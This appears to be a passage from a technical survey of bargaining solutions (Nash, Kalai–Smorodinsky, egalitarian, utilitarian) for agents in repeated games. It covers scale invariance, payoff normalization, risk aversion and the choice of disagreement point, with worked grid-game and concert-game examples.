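The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies scale invariance. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by ten also multiplies its ideal payoff by ten, so the fractions that the solution equalizes stay the same. The solution also satisfies a limited form of independence, because deleting outcomes has no effect as long as the old target and both ideal payoffs remain. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, used this limited form of independence, together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a form of individual monotonicity, to single out an extension of the solution to any number of players.

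*Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls a rule "standard" if it satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, which means that the units used to measure utility don't affect the outcome. The Nash solution is the only standard rule that is independent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that is monotonic, so a designer who wants a standard rule must give up independence or monotonicity.

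Theorists have arrived at the Nash solution more often than at other solutions. In an introduction that *Bargaining Solutions* (2011) reprints in part, Thomson warns against reading too much into that. He says theorists like axioms that simplify a problem, which tend to be independence and invariance axioms, and the Nash solution happens to satisfy many of them. He thinks people outside the field find monotonicity easier to understand and accept. This seems to favour monotonicity for an agent that has to justify its proposals to a human partner.

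### The egalitarian solution and the price of strong monotonicity

A rule can satisfy both independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity if it gives up scale invariance. In the version of Kalai's theorem that Kıbrıs proves, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

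Kalai also considered negotiation in steps, where the players first bargain over a small set of plans and later over a larger set, with their first agreement as the new disagreement point. This naturally describes agents that discover new plans as they play. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, the players would first agree on (0.75, 0.75) and then learn of the plan that pays (1, 0.7). Under the egalitarian solution, they end up at about (0.77, 0.77) whether they bargain in steps or all at once. Under the Nash solution, they end up at about (0.79, 0.76) in steps and (1, 0.7) all at once. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they end up at about (0.79, 0.76) in steps and (0.77, 0.77) all at once. Under either of these last two solutions, two agents that learned about the same plans in a different order could therefore have different targets.

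The theorem requires only weak Pareto optimality, since no rule can satisfy full Pareto optimality, symmetry and strong monotonicity in every game. Suppose only one plan is better than disagreement, and it gives the players (0.5, 1). A Pareto-optimal rule must pick it. If a second plan giving (1, 0.5) becomes available, the game is symmetric, so a rule that is Pareto optimal and symmetric must give both players 0.75. Player 2's payoff then falls from 1 to 0.75 because an option was added, which violates strong monotonicity. The egalitarian solution is strongly monotonic and avoids the contradiction by giving both players 0.5 in the first game, even though player 2 could get 0.5 more without reducing player 1's payoff.

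Player 2 can waste it only if the game allows free disposal, which means that players can throw payoff away. For example, if (0.5, 1) is feasible, so is (0.5, 0.5). Kıbrıs includes free disposal in the definition of a bargaining problem, but a repeated game does not guarantee it. The feasible set contains only the payoffs in the table and mixtures of them, and the table may have no action that lowers player 2's payoff by half a point without changing player 1's.

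Without free disposal, the egalitarian solution's efficiency depends on how it is defined. If the only plans pay (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), a rule that selects the highest equal advantages must choose (0, 0), because no other outcome has equal advantages, although both players would prefer the other plan. Kıbrıs points out that the egalitarian solution can violate even weak Pareto optimality in such games. A rule that maximizes the smaller advantage avoids this, because making both players better off always raises the smaller advantage. It may still select an outcome that is only weakly Pareto optimal, such as (3, 3) in the previous section's tie with (3, 4).

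Designers of learning agents usually choose efficiency over strong monotonicity. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, define the egalitarian target of a repeated game by the leximin rule, with gains measured from the maximin values. An agent with this target would choose (0.5, 1) when that is the only good plan, but would cut its partner from 1 to 0.75 if the second plan became available. The leximin refinement gives up strong monotonicity in exactly the games where it changes the outcome.

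### The case for the largest total

Thomson finds that three solutions and their variants recur in the literature on bargaining axioms, and the utilitarian solution is not one of them. It satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry (if the rule breaks ties evenly) and independence of irrelevant alternatives. But it can leave a player below its disagreement payoff, it depends on the units used to measure payoffs, and it fails even the weakest of the monotonicity axioms. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, the new plan raises the largest total payoff from 1.5 to 1.7, so the utilitarian solution moves to (1, 0.7) and player 2's payoff falls.

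The arguments for it start from uncertainty, in one case about which game the agents will face. Suppose that in half of all rounds, chosen at random, the available plans give payoffs of (1, 0) or (0, 3), and in the other half they give (3, 0) or (0, 1). Disagreement always gives both agents zero. The agents can apply their rule separately to each kind of round or agree in advance on a policy that covers both.

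| Solution | Average if they apply it to each kind of round | Average if they agree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |
| Nash | 1 each | 1.5 each |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1 each | 1.5 each |
| Egalitarian | 0.75 each | 1.5 each |

The best policy gives each player everything in the rounds where that player has the most to gain. The utilitarian solution does this without planning ahead. Under the other three solutions, agents that consider one kind of round at a time keep compensating whichever player is worse off in that round, which leaves both players with less over the long run.

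Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this into two theorems. The first uses a linearity condition, which requires that agreeing in advance and waiting always give the same average payoffs. Any Pareto-optimal rule that meets this condition must be utilitarian, possibly with fixed weights on the players. The second uses a weaker concavity condition, which requires only that nobody ever lose by agreeing in advance. A rule that meets this condition and also satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The theorems matter little for an agent that can plan over all its games at once, since it can treat them as one large game. They matter more for an agent that meets its partner in one situation after another and cannot foresee what is coming.

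The other argument for the utilitarian solution is based on someone who has an equal chance of being either player and cares about expected payoff. They would value an outcome at ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is half the total payoff, so the utilitarian outcome is best for them. In the concert game, they would value Bach every night at 2.5, equal turns at 2.25, and Stravinsky every night at 2.

John Harsanyi made this argument well known, and in 1955 he added a theorem that doesn't need the imagined lottery over roles. Suppose each person and an impartial observer choose among gambles as expected-utility theory requires, and the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone concerned is. Then the observer must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, so equal weights need a separate argument and a common scale for utility.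 It also applies poorly when people disagree about the probabilities, as two learning agents may well do.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum does not reflect whether everyone gets a fair chance. If two plans have the same total but favour different players, alternating between them gives the same sum as always using one, yet most people would think alternating is better.

de Jonge (2023), in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces*, gives the role argument a form that fits software. He considers negotiating agents with a finite list of possible deals, models their decisions about how far to concede as a game, and has to choose among that game's several equilibria. He assumes that an agent will play each side equally often, or with equal probability. Under this assumption, he concludes, purely self-interested agents should in most cases accept the deal with the largest sum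 of utilities, where the Nash solution would pick the largest product. An agent in this position adds up its own payoffs from the two roles, so the argument avoids the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's.

Players in a repeated game, however, do not change roles. In the asymmetric grid game, someone with an equal chance of being A or B would expect 37.5 points per round from the utilitarian solution and 37.2 from the egalitarian one. The utilitarian solution raises the average by about a third of a point but gives B −10 instead of 37.2. B can guarantee itself 0 by refusing to cooperate, so it has no reason to follow the utilitarian plan, even if it would have agreed to it before knowing its role.

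The argument is better suited to a company that will place copies of one agent on both sides of many similar interactions and cares about their combined results. Even that company has to leave each copy's partner with enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A human partner who already knows which side they are on has much less reason to accept the argument.

### How the properties line up

The four rules differ most in what the payoff numbers mean. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) writes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as something real, such as willingness to pay. According to Thomson, whether the need for interpersonal comparison is a merit or a limitation depends on the context.

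The Nash solution is also arguably a compromise between the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which do make such comparisons. Rachmilevitch (2023) notes that it always lies between them on the frontier. If player 2 gains more than player 1 at the Nash solution, the frontier there is steeper than 45 degrees, so shifting payoff further towards player 2 raises the total, while shifting it towards player 1 makes the gains more equal. In the concert game with disagreement at (0, 0), the egalitarian, Nash and utilitarian solutions are (2, 2), (3, 1.5) and (4, 1), respectively.

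The table gives the properties for two players and assumes that the disagreement point stays fixed.

| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Weak only; full with leximin | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes, if it breaks ties evenly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes, apart from ties | Yes | Yes | No |
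| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | Yes; not with leximin | No | No |
| No player below its disagreement payoff | Only as an added restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works without interpersonal comparison | No | No | Yes | Yes |

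## What happens when one player's payoffs are measured in another unit?

Whoever writes an agent's reward function chooses its unit. If B's designer in the grid game had awarded 200 points for a goal and deducted 20 for each move, instead of 100 and 10, B's preferences and the available schedules would be the same. But the players might settle on a different schedule, depending on the bargaining solution they use.

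Multiplying all of B's payoffs by a positive number k multiplies its disagreement payoff and ideal payoff by k too, so its advantage x₂ − d₂ becomes k(x₂ − d₂).

- **Nash:** The product becomes k(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). Every outcome's product grows by the factor k, so the outcome that had the largest product still has it.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** B's ideal advantage also grows by the factor k, so the fractions stay the same, as in the previous section.
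- **Egalitarian:** The rule now compares x₁ − d₁ with k(x₂ − d₂). If the players can equalize these, A's advantage is k times B's in the old units.
- **Utilitarian:** The sum becomes x₁ + kx₂, so k acts as a weight on B's payoff.

The table shows the results of applying this to the asymmetric grid game, with the targets converted back to the original units. As before, the calculation treats the edge from (32.13, 42.13) to (85, −10) as the whole frontier.

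| Solution | k = 1/2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (32.1, 42.1) | (37.2, 37.2) | (49.7, 24.8) |
| Utilitarian, if neither player may fall below 0 | (74.9, 0) | (74.9, 0) | (32.1, 42.1) |
| Nash | (37.4, 36.9) | (37.4, 36.9) | (37.4, 36.9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (47.7, 26.8) | (47.7, 26.8) | (47.7, 26.8) |

Doubling B's payoffs moves the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions in opposite directions. Under the egalitarian solution, B seems to gain twice as much from each shared walk, so it has to step aside in a third of the rounds instead of a tenth to keep the gains equal. At k = 10, A gets 68.0 and B gets 6.8. Under the utilitarian solution, each of B's points counts double, so B no longer steps aside.

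The utilitarian solution also jumps. Each time B steps aside, A gains 52.87 points and B loses 52.13, so the solution switches at k = 52.87/52.13, or about 1.014. A change of less than 1.5% in B's unit is enough to move B from 0 to 42.1.

At that value of k, every mixture of the two plans has the same total, and the mixture with equal gains is the Nash solution. This is an example of Shapley's observation that the Nash solution is both utilitarian and egalitarian in some choice of units. The Nash and egalitarian solutions nearly coincided in the original game because Munoz de Cote and Littman gave both players the same rewards and step costs, which happened to put the units within 1.5% of the ones that make the two solutions identical. At k = 2, the solutions differ by about 12 points for each player.

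The assumption about the frontier affects the egalitarian figure for k = 1/2 the most. If B walks left without waiting for A, B can get about 44.4 in the original units and A scores nothing. At the published corner, B has 21.1 in the halved units and A has 32.1, so the egalitarian solution would include some rounds in which B doesn't wait. A's average would fall to about 21, while B would gain less than one point in the original units. The egalitarian solution raises the payoff of the player who is behind however much the player who is ahead loses, and the choice of unit can determine which player is behind.

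### Normalization as a hidden comparison

A natural remedy is to put both players' payoffs on a common scale before comparing them. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) assumes, for simplicity, that each player's payoffs run from 0 in its worst cell of the table to 1 in its best. Multiplying a player's reward function by ten then leaves the target unchanged.

Normalization still makes an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that going from worst to best matters equally to both players. Pivato (2007) writes in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that scaling each player's payoffs from its disagreement payoff to its ideal payoff amounts to "legislating" that the players' fallbacks are morally equivalent and that their best outcomes are too. Preferences among gambles provide no evidence for either claim.

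The effect of normalizing payoffs depends on which payoffs are set to 0 and 1. If 0 is the disagreement payoff and 1 is the ideal payoff, a player's normalized payoff is the fraction it receives of its maximum possible gain over the disagreement payoff. The egalitarian solution on this scale equalizes these fractions, so it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

If the scale instead runs from a player's worst payoff mᵢ to its best payoff Mᵢ, its normalized advantage is (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(Mᵢ − mᵢ). Equalizing these advantages gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only if the distance from disagreement to ideal, Iᵢ − dᵢ, is the same fraction of Mᵢ − mᵢ for both players. There is usually no reason to expect this when the scale includes outcomes below the disagreement point.

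The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in symmetric games. In Crandall's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have a maximin value of 0.2, so the bottom fifth of each player's 0-to-1 payoff scale lies below the disagreement point and the distortion is the same for both. The solutions differ in his "Security Game", where player 1 can guarantee itself 0.84 and player 2 only 0.33. The range from the disagreement payoff to the ideal payoff covers 16% of player 1's scale and about 39% of player 2's. The egalitarian solution is (1, 0.67), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.98, 0.68). The difference is small here, and Crandall's agents consider many possible targets rather than computing a single bargaining solution.

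In the grid game, the difference is larger. A player that keeps bumping into the other loses 10 points per step until the round ends, for an average of −200. This happened to both players in one of Munoz de Cote and Littman's runs. A's full scale therefore runs from −200 to 85, and B's from −200 to 42.1. The distance from the disagreement payoff to the ideal payoff is 26% of A's scale and 17% of B's. Equalizing the normalized advantages gives (40.2, 34.2), compared with (47.7, 26.8) for Kalai–Smorodinsky.

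A scale that includes the worst outcomes also depends on how much players could lose by mistake. Suppose B gained a new way to lose 400 points through its own error, while its maximin value stayed the same. B's scale would widen, so its gains would look smaller, and its target payoff would rise from 34.2 to at least 42.1.

### Adding up normalized payoffs

Designers can also normalize payoffs and then apply the utilitarian rule, which is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive it from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for turning individual preferences into a social ranking. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives differs from Nash's axiom of the same name. Arrow's version requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two.

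Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part of that axiom that prevents society from taking the strength of preferences into account. They quote the argument that we can't say one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another prefers *y* to *x* without seeing how both people compare these options with other alternatives. On this view, any method that measures strength of preference will have the sensitivity to unused outcomes seen in the previous example.

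In bargaining, relative utilitarianism measures each player's gain as a fraction of that player's ideal advantage and maximizes the sum. In the grid game, each time B steps aside, A gains 71% of its ideal advantage and B loses 124% of its own. The best plan by this measure is therefore to walk left together every round, which is at the opposite end of the frontier from the ordinary utilitarian solution.

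Each way of normalizing amounts to choosing a value of k:

| Scale | Implied k | Egalitarian on this scale | Utilitarian on this scale, with the floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | (37.2, 37.2) | (74.9, 0) |
| Worst to best payoff | 1.18 | (40.2, 34.2) | (32.1, 42.1) |
| Disagreement to ideal payoff | 1.78 | (47.7, 26.8), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | (32.1, 42.1), relative utilitarianism |

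The Nash solution needs no value of k. *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* notes that it lies between the normalized egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, just as it lies between the ordinary ones. Here, B steps aside in 29.4% of rounds under the normalized egalitarian solution, 10.0% under the Nash solution, and 0% under the normalized utilitarian solution.

Pivato gives two arguments for relative utilitarianism. In the first, an arbitrator ranks entire bargaining solutions. The arbitrator must prefer a solution that is better for everyone, treat random mixtures of solutions consistently, and be indifferent about which player receives the whole surplus in every negotiation. An arbitrator who can rank all solutions under these conditions must put relative utilitarianism first. The third condition introduces the interpersonal comparison, which in the grid game treats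 A's 74.9 points as equivalent to B's 42.1.

His second argument adds scale invariance to the role argument from the previous section. For a certain class of random negotiations, someone equally likely to be on either side of each negotiation would prefer relative utilitarianism to any other solution that does not depend on the unit. This argument is also weak when players know their roles.

Other derivations also lead to relative utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights on individual utilities open, and *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* sets them using three axioms about how a planner trades off different people's chances of getting their favourite outcome. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, starts from the idea that a bargaining solution should behave like the choice of a single person who obeys the expected-utility axioms, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions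 do not. Relative utilitarianism follows from standard axioms and the requirement that randomizing over actions never makes a player strictly better or worse off. Someone who agrees with Diamond that taking turns can be fairer than always favouring one player will reject Peitler's starting point.

These results show what follows from treating everyone's best outcomes as equally good and everyone's worst outcomes as equally bad, but they give little reason to believe this is true. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that 0–1 utility scales have appeared many times in the literature and have drawn criticism almost as often. A 0–1 scale gives two people equal weight even if one cares intensely about a decision and the other barely notices it.

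### Normalizing by variance

Variance normalization divides each player's payoffs by their standard deviation, so that a typical difference between outcomes counts equally for both players. The resulting scale depends less on a single extreme outcome than one based on the highest and lowest payoffs, but someone has to decide which outcomes to include and how much weight to give each.

In the concert game, with equal weight on the four cells, the standard deviations are 1.66 for player 1 and 0.83 for player 2. Dividing by them halves player 1's payoffs relative to player 2's, just as a 0–1 scale would. The game becomes symmetric, and every point on the frontier has the same normalized total. Suppose a second hall also offers Bach, on the same terms. The players still have to choose the same hall to meet, so the feasible set is unchanged, but the table now has nine cells. The standard deviations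 become 1.66 and 0.68, which gives player 2's payoffs more weight, so the utilitarian solution now selects Stravinsky every night.

A 0–1 scale would not change in this example. Variance normalization is even harder to apply to the grid game, which has no natural list of outcomes. Munoz de Cote and Littman point out that a table of all its strategies would be infinitely large, because a round can last any number of steps. Software can avoid this problem by dividing each agent's rewards by their running standard deviation during training, which uses only the outcomes the agents encounter. If the agents then equalize or add up those rewards, their training history determines whose gains count for more.

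### What a scale-invariant rule cannot register

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid choosing k by giving the same answer for every k, even when a change in k reflects something real. Volij and Winter (2002) illustrate this in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* with two people who divide 50 poker chips. Each chip gives its owner a 1% chance of winning a dollar, and without an agreement neither person gets any chips. The two are in identical positions, so any symmetric and efficient solution gives them 25 chips each.

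Suppose each chip now gives player 2 a 2% chance of winning, while player 1's chips are worth the same as before. Player 2's payoffs have doubled, so a scale-invariant rule must leave the division at 25 chips each, which gives player 1 a 25% chance of winning and player 2 a 50% chance. If we treat the dollar as equally valuable to both, the egalitarian solution gives player 1 two thirds of the chips, so that each has a 33% chance. The utilitarian solution gives player 2 all 50 chips and a certain win.

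Volij and Winter argue that the usual argument for scale invariance does not cover this case, because it concerns two descriptions of the same situation. Here the numbers represent preferences as before, but the chips are worth more to player 2. The axiom applies anyway, because rescaling player 2's utility and making the chips worth more to player 2 change the feasible set in the same way.

Differences in need also have no effect on either solution. Suppose the points in the grid game are dollars, A is rich and B is poor, and everyone agrees that a dollar does B ten times as much good. The Nash solution still has B step aside in 10% of the rounds, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in 29%. A mediator who knows B's circumstances cannot use that knowledge within either rule.

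Even if a designer allows the comparison, they must still decide how to respond to it. With k = 10, the utilitarian solution gives B 42.1 dollars because B benefits more than A from each dollar. The egalitarian solution gives B 6.8 dollars because that does B as much good as 68 dollars does A. A designer who wants the agent to favour people in greater need would have to use the utilitarian solution here, or measure how well off each person is overall instead of how much they gain from the agreement.

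The main argument against comparing players' utilities is still that utility theory provides no basis for it. A rule that depends on such comparisons also gives players a reason to misstate their scales, which a later section covers.

However, people often compare one person's gain with another's loss when they bargain. Rachmilevitch gives the example of someone asking for a favour because "it will only cost you a little but will help me a lot". Most people would understand this appeal and might act on it, but scale-invariant rules cannot take it into account.

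Whether to require scale invariance depends on where the payoffs come from. The travellers in Shedlezki and Agmon's experiments measured their gains in time saved, so it is at least meaningful to say that one saved ten minutes more than the other. Two separately trained agents whose reward functions came from different designers have no such common measure. Scale invariance seems the safer choice for them, because any value of k would reflect how the designers happened to scale the rewards.

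### Risk aversion

A change in a player's attitude to risk can affect all four solutions, because it changes the player's utilities nonlinearly, whereas a change of unit only multiplies them by a constant. Garrido-Merchán gives a simple example in which two players divide one unit of some good and get nothing if they disagree. Player 1 is risk neutral, so its utility is its share *x*. Player 2 is risk averse, and its utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*), so it values a guaranteed quarter of the good as much as an even chance of getting all of it.

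The Nash solution maximizes *x*√(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so player 1 gets 2/3. At an equal split, moving 1% of the good to player 1 raises player 1's utility by about 2% and lowers player 2's by only about 1%, so the product goes up. Further transfers keep raising the product until player 1 has two thirds, where the two percentage changes are equal.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each player's ideal payoff is 1, because either could in principle get everything. The solution therefore requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), or *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, which gives player 1 about 0.618. The other two solutions can be worked out in the same way, and doubling player 2's utility shows which ones depend on its unit:

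| Solution | Player 1's share if player 2's utility is √(1 − *x*) | Player 1's share if it is 2√(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | 0 |

Both scale-invariant solutions give the risk-averse player less than half, and the Nash solution gives it less than Kalai–Smorodinsky does. The player's share shrinks as its risk aversion grows. If player 2's utility is the fourth root of its share, player 1 gets 0.8 under Nash and about 0.72 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid judgements about need by using a scale-invariant rule. A person for whom the first small share is vital and the rest matters little has this kind of utility function, and will get a smaller share because of it.

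Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern holds generally when players divide a good without risk. If we replace one player with someone more risk averse, the other player does better under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Here, "more risk averse" means more averse to every possible gamble, including those that might end in no agreement.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the result depends heavily on that last condition. Suppose we compare two people only on gambles among shares above some low cut-off, leaving out disagreement and the worst deals. However low the cut-off, one person can be more risk averse than the other on all these gambles and still get a larger share against every opponent. The Nash solution depends on a player's aversion to gambles over outcomes no better than the deal it would otherwise get.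 An agent therefore cannot infer how its partner's risk aversion affects the target by observing how the partner handles moderate risks.

Volij and Winter question why attitudes to risk should affect the agreed split, since that split is certain. The model includes no probability that the talks will break down, so fear of a breakdown can't explain the effect. Volij and Winter repeat the analysis with Yaari's dual theory, in which people value money in proportion to its amount and express risk aversion by distorting probabilities. Two risk-averse players then split the good equally, however risk averse either of them is. The penalty in the square-root example therefore arises because expected-utility theory uses one curve to describe both a person's attitude to risk and how much each extra unit is worth to them.

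The effect can also reverse when agreements are risky. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) consider agreements that might leave a player worse off than disagreement. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept such an agreement, so risk aversion can be an advantage under the Nash solution. For games with a certain disagreement outcome, they identify those in which risk aversion helps a player, hurts the player or makes no difference.

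The grid game has an agreement of this kind if we treat each plan's average as a fixed payment for the round and alternation as a lottery. B gets −10 whenever it steps aside, which is less than the 0 it could guarantee itself. Suppose B becomes more averse to losses, so that losing 10 points is as bad for it as losing 20 was before, while its gains are worth the same. Under the Nash solution, B then steps aside in 3.5% of rounds instead of 10%. In the original points, the target moves from (37.4, 36.9) to about (34.0, 40.3), so B gains about three points per round at A's expense by being more risk-averse.

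## What should count as the result of failing to cooperate?

The grid game calculations have measured gains from the players' maximin values, and most of the concert game calculations from the payoffs of spending the evening apart. Each baseline is a guess about what the players would do if they never settled on a target. Other guesses are also reasonable, and under one of them the choice among the four solutions doesn't matter in the grid game.

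### Five candidates

| Disagreement point | What the players do after a breakdown | Payoffs in the concert game |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | They have nothing more to do with each other | (0, 0) |
| Maximin values | Each defends itself against a partner that tries to do it as much damage as possible | (4/3, 2/3) |
| One-round Nash equilibrium | Each plays a best reply and ignores later rounds | (4, 1), (2, 2) or (4/3, 2/3) |
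| Current play | They carry on as they are | (1.5, 0.75), if each now tosses a private coin |
| Chosen threats | Each carries out a threat it picked beforehand to improve its bargain | (0, 0), as worked out below |

Zero is the simplest candidate, but it only makes sense if some real outcome pays zero. Stastny and colleagues write the Nash rule in their main text as the product of the two payoffs, which amounts to using (0, 0) as the disagreement point. This works in the concert game because the players do get zero when they miss each other. But if we add 10 to all of player 1's payoffs, which changes nothing about the situation, the product selects Stravinsky every night instead of equal turns. The version in their appendix avoids this problem by subtracting the disagreement payoffs first.

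A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself, even if its partner does its worst. Munoz de Cote and Littman argue that no rational player would agree to less. Tossou and colleagues use the same values because they want their agent to be safe against any opponent, including one that never cooperates. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs has to spend rounds learning these values. When the likely error in its estimate of either player's maximin value is too large, Tossou and colleagues' algorithm interrupts cooperation to play the action that contributes most to that error.

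Each maximin value is reasonable by itself, but the pair can be an odd description of a breakdown. Each value is calculated separately, on the assumption that the partner tries only to minimize that player's payoff, regardless of its own. When player 2 in the concert game gained the option of staying at home, player 1's maximin value fell to 0 while player 2's stayed at 2/3. No joint play produces (0, 2/3), because player 2 gets a positive payoff only on evenings when player 1 does too. If player 2 punished player 1 by staying at home, it would also get 0.

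Using a one-round Nash equilibrium as the fallback assumes that the players stop trying to influence each other's later choices. This gives a clear fallback in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players defect. The concert game has three such equilibria, and two of them are the ends of the frontier. If the fallback is Bach every night, player 1 already has its favourite outcome and will accept no other, so the choice of equilibrium decides the whole bargain.

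The same thing happens in the grid game. The walk to the left is an equilibrium of a single round, with payoffs of (32.1, 42.1), which is on the frontier. If this is the disagreement point, B would lose by stepping aside even once, so all four solutions select the walk to the left every round, provided the utilitarian solution is not allowed to leave a player below its fallback. In Munoz de Cote and Littman's version of chicken, the maximin values are 43.7 each and the egalitarian target is 83.6 each. One algorithm found a one-round equilibrium that gives one player 88.3 and the other 43.7. If that were the fallback, the first player would reject the target of 83.6.

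Current play is a natural choice for agents that are already interacting. Abreu and Pearce give the example of two countries whose unilateral policies affect each other before they sign a treaty on trade or pollution. But using current play gives each side a reason to behave worse before talks begin. In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) let the final allocation depend on both the status quo and a separate threat point. They also drop symmetry, and get a class of solutions rather than a single formula.

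Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, suggest a way to choose among the candidate disagreement points. They study people who take turns making offers, and find that the result approaches the Nash solution when the pressure to settle is slight. The right disagreement point depends on the source of that pressure. It is what the parties get while the talks continue if they dislike delay, and what they get after the talks collapse if they fear a collapse. Agents that keep playing rounds while they negotiate are closer to the first case, which favours using their payoffs from those rounds rather than the payoffs from the worst they could do to each other.

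### How far the target moves

Suppose player A in the grid game finds a way to guarantee itself 20 points per round, while B's fallback and the frontier stay the same. Or suppose A instead finds a way to hold B to −20. The table shows the targets in each case, again treating the edge between the two published corners as the whole frontier.

| Solution | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (20, 0) | Fallback (0, −20) |
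|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (37.2, 37.2) | (47.2, 27.2) | (47.2, 27.2) |
| Nash | (37.4, 36.9) | (47.4, 27.0) | (47.6, 26.9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (47.7, 26.8) | (50.8, 23.7) | (54.6, 19.9) |
| Utilitarian, with neither player below its fallback | (74.9, 0) | (74.9, 0) | (85, −10) |

Under the egalitarian solution, raising A's fallback by 20 points raises A's payoff by about 10. At the old target, A's gain over its fallback is now 20 points smaller, and the players split this shortfall almost equally because they can trade payoffs at nearly one for one. The solution depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks, so lowering B's by 20 has exactly the same effect.

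A also gains 10 points under the Nash solution, which is the midpoint of the extended edge. Raising A's fallback by 20 points moves one end of that edge 20 points in A's favor, so the midpoint moves 10 points.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, raising A's fallback gains A only 3.2 points. A's ideal payoff is still 74.9, so its ideal advantage shrinks from 74.9 to 54.9, and it needs fewer points above its fallback to get the same fraction of that advantage. Lowering B's fallback helps A more than twice as much, because B will now accept any outcome on the frontier, which raises A's ideal payoff to 85.

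A's fallback does not affect the utilitarian solution, because A already gets far more than 20. Only B's fallback stops the solution from going to the end of the frontier, so lowering that fallback reduces B's payoff by 10 points.

An agent's partner can therefore raise its own target payoff without offering anything more, either by improving its own fallback or by worsening the agent's. If the agent takes the partner's word for what it would get elsewhere, the partner may only need to lie. Under the egalitarian or Nash solution, A would gain 10 points per round by falsely convincing B that A's fallback was 20. Lahiri (1989), in *Threat Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information and Nash Solution*, asks under what conditions players would report their disagreement payoffs truthfully in equilibrium. When both agents know the full payoff table, they can compute the maximin values themselves,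 so neither can lie about them, but both still have an incentive to acquire new threats.

The incentive is hardest to avoid under the egalitarian solution. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* shows that, for two players, this is the only solution that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, some standard conditions, and a requirement that a player's payoff strictly rise with its own fallback. Under the Nash solution, a player's payoff may not change when its fallback rises. On the earlier frontier with corners at (0, 6), (4, 5) and (7, 0), raising player 1's fallback from 0 to 1 leaves the Nash solution at (4, 5) but moves the egalitarian solution from (4.375, 4.375) to (4.75, 3.75). A later section covers how people respond to such changes.

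### When a new fallback leaves the target alone

In the concert game, replacing (0, 0) with the maximin values (4/3, 2/3) raises both fallbacks:

| Solution | From (0, 0) | From (4/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (2, 2) | (2.44, 1.78) |
| Nash | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| Utilitarian | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

Player 1's disagreement payoff rises by twice as much as player 2's, so the egalitarian solution moves in player 1's favour. Relative to the new disagreement point, Stravinsky every night would give player 1 an advantage of 0.67 and player 2 an advantage of 1.33. The players get an equal advantage of 1.11 each if they choose Bach on two evenings in every nine.

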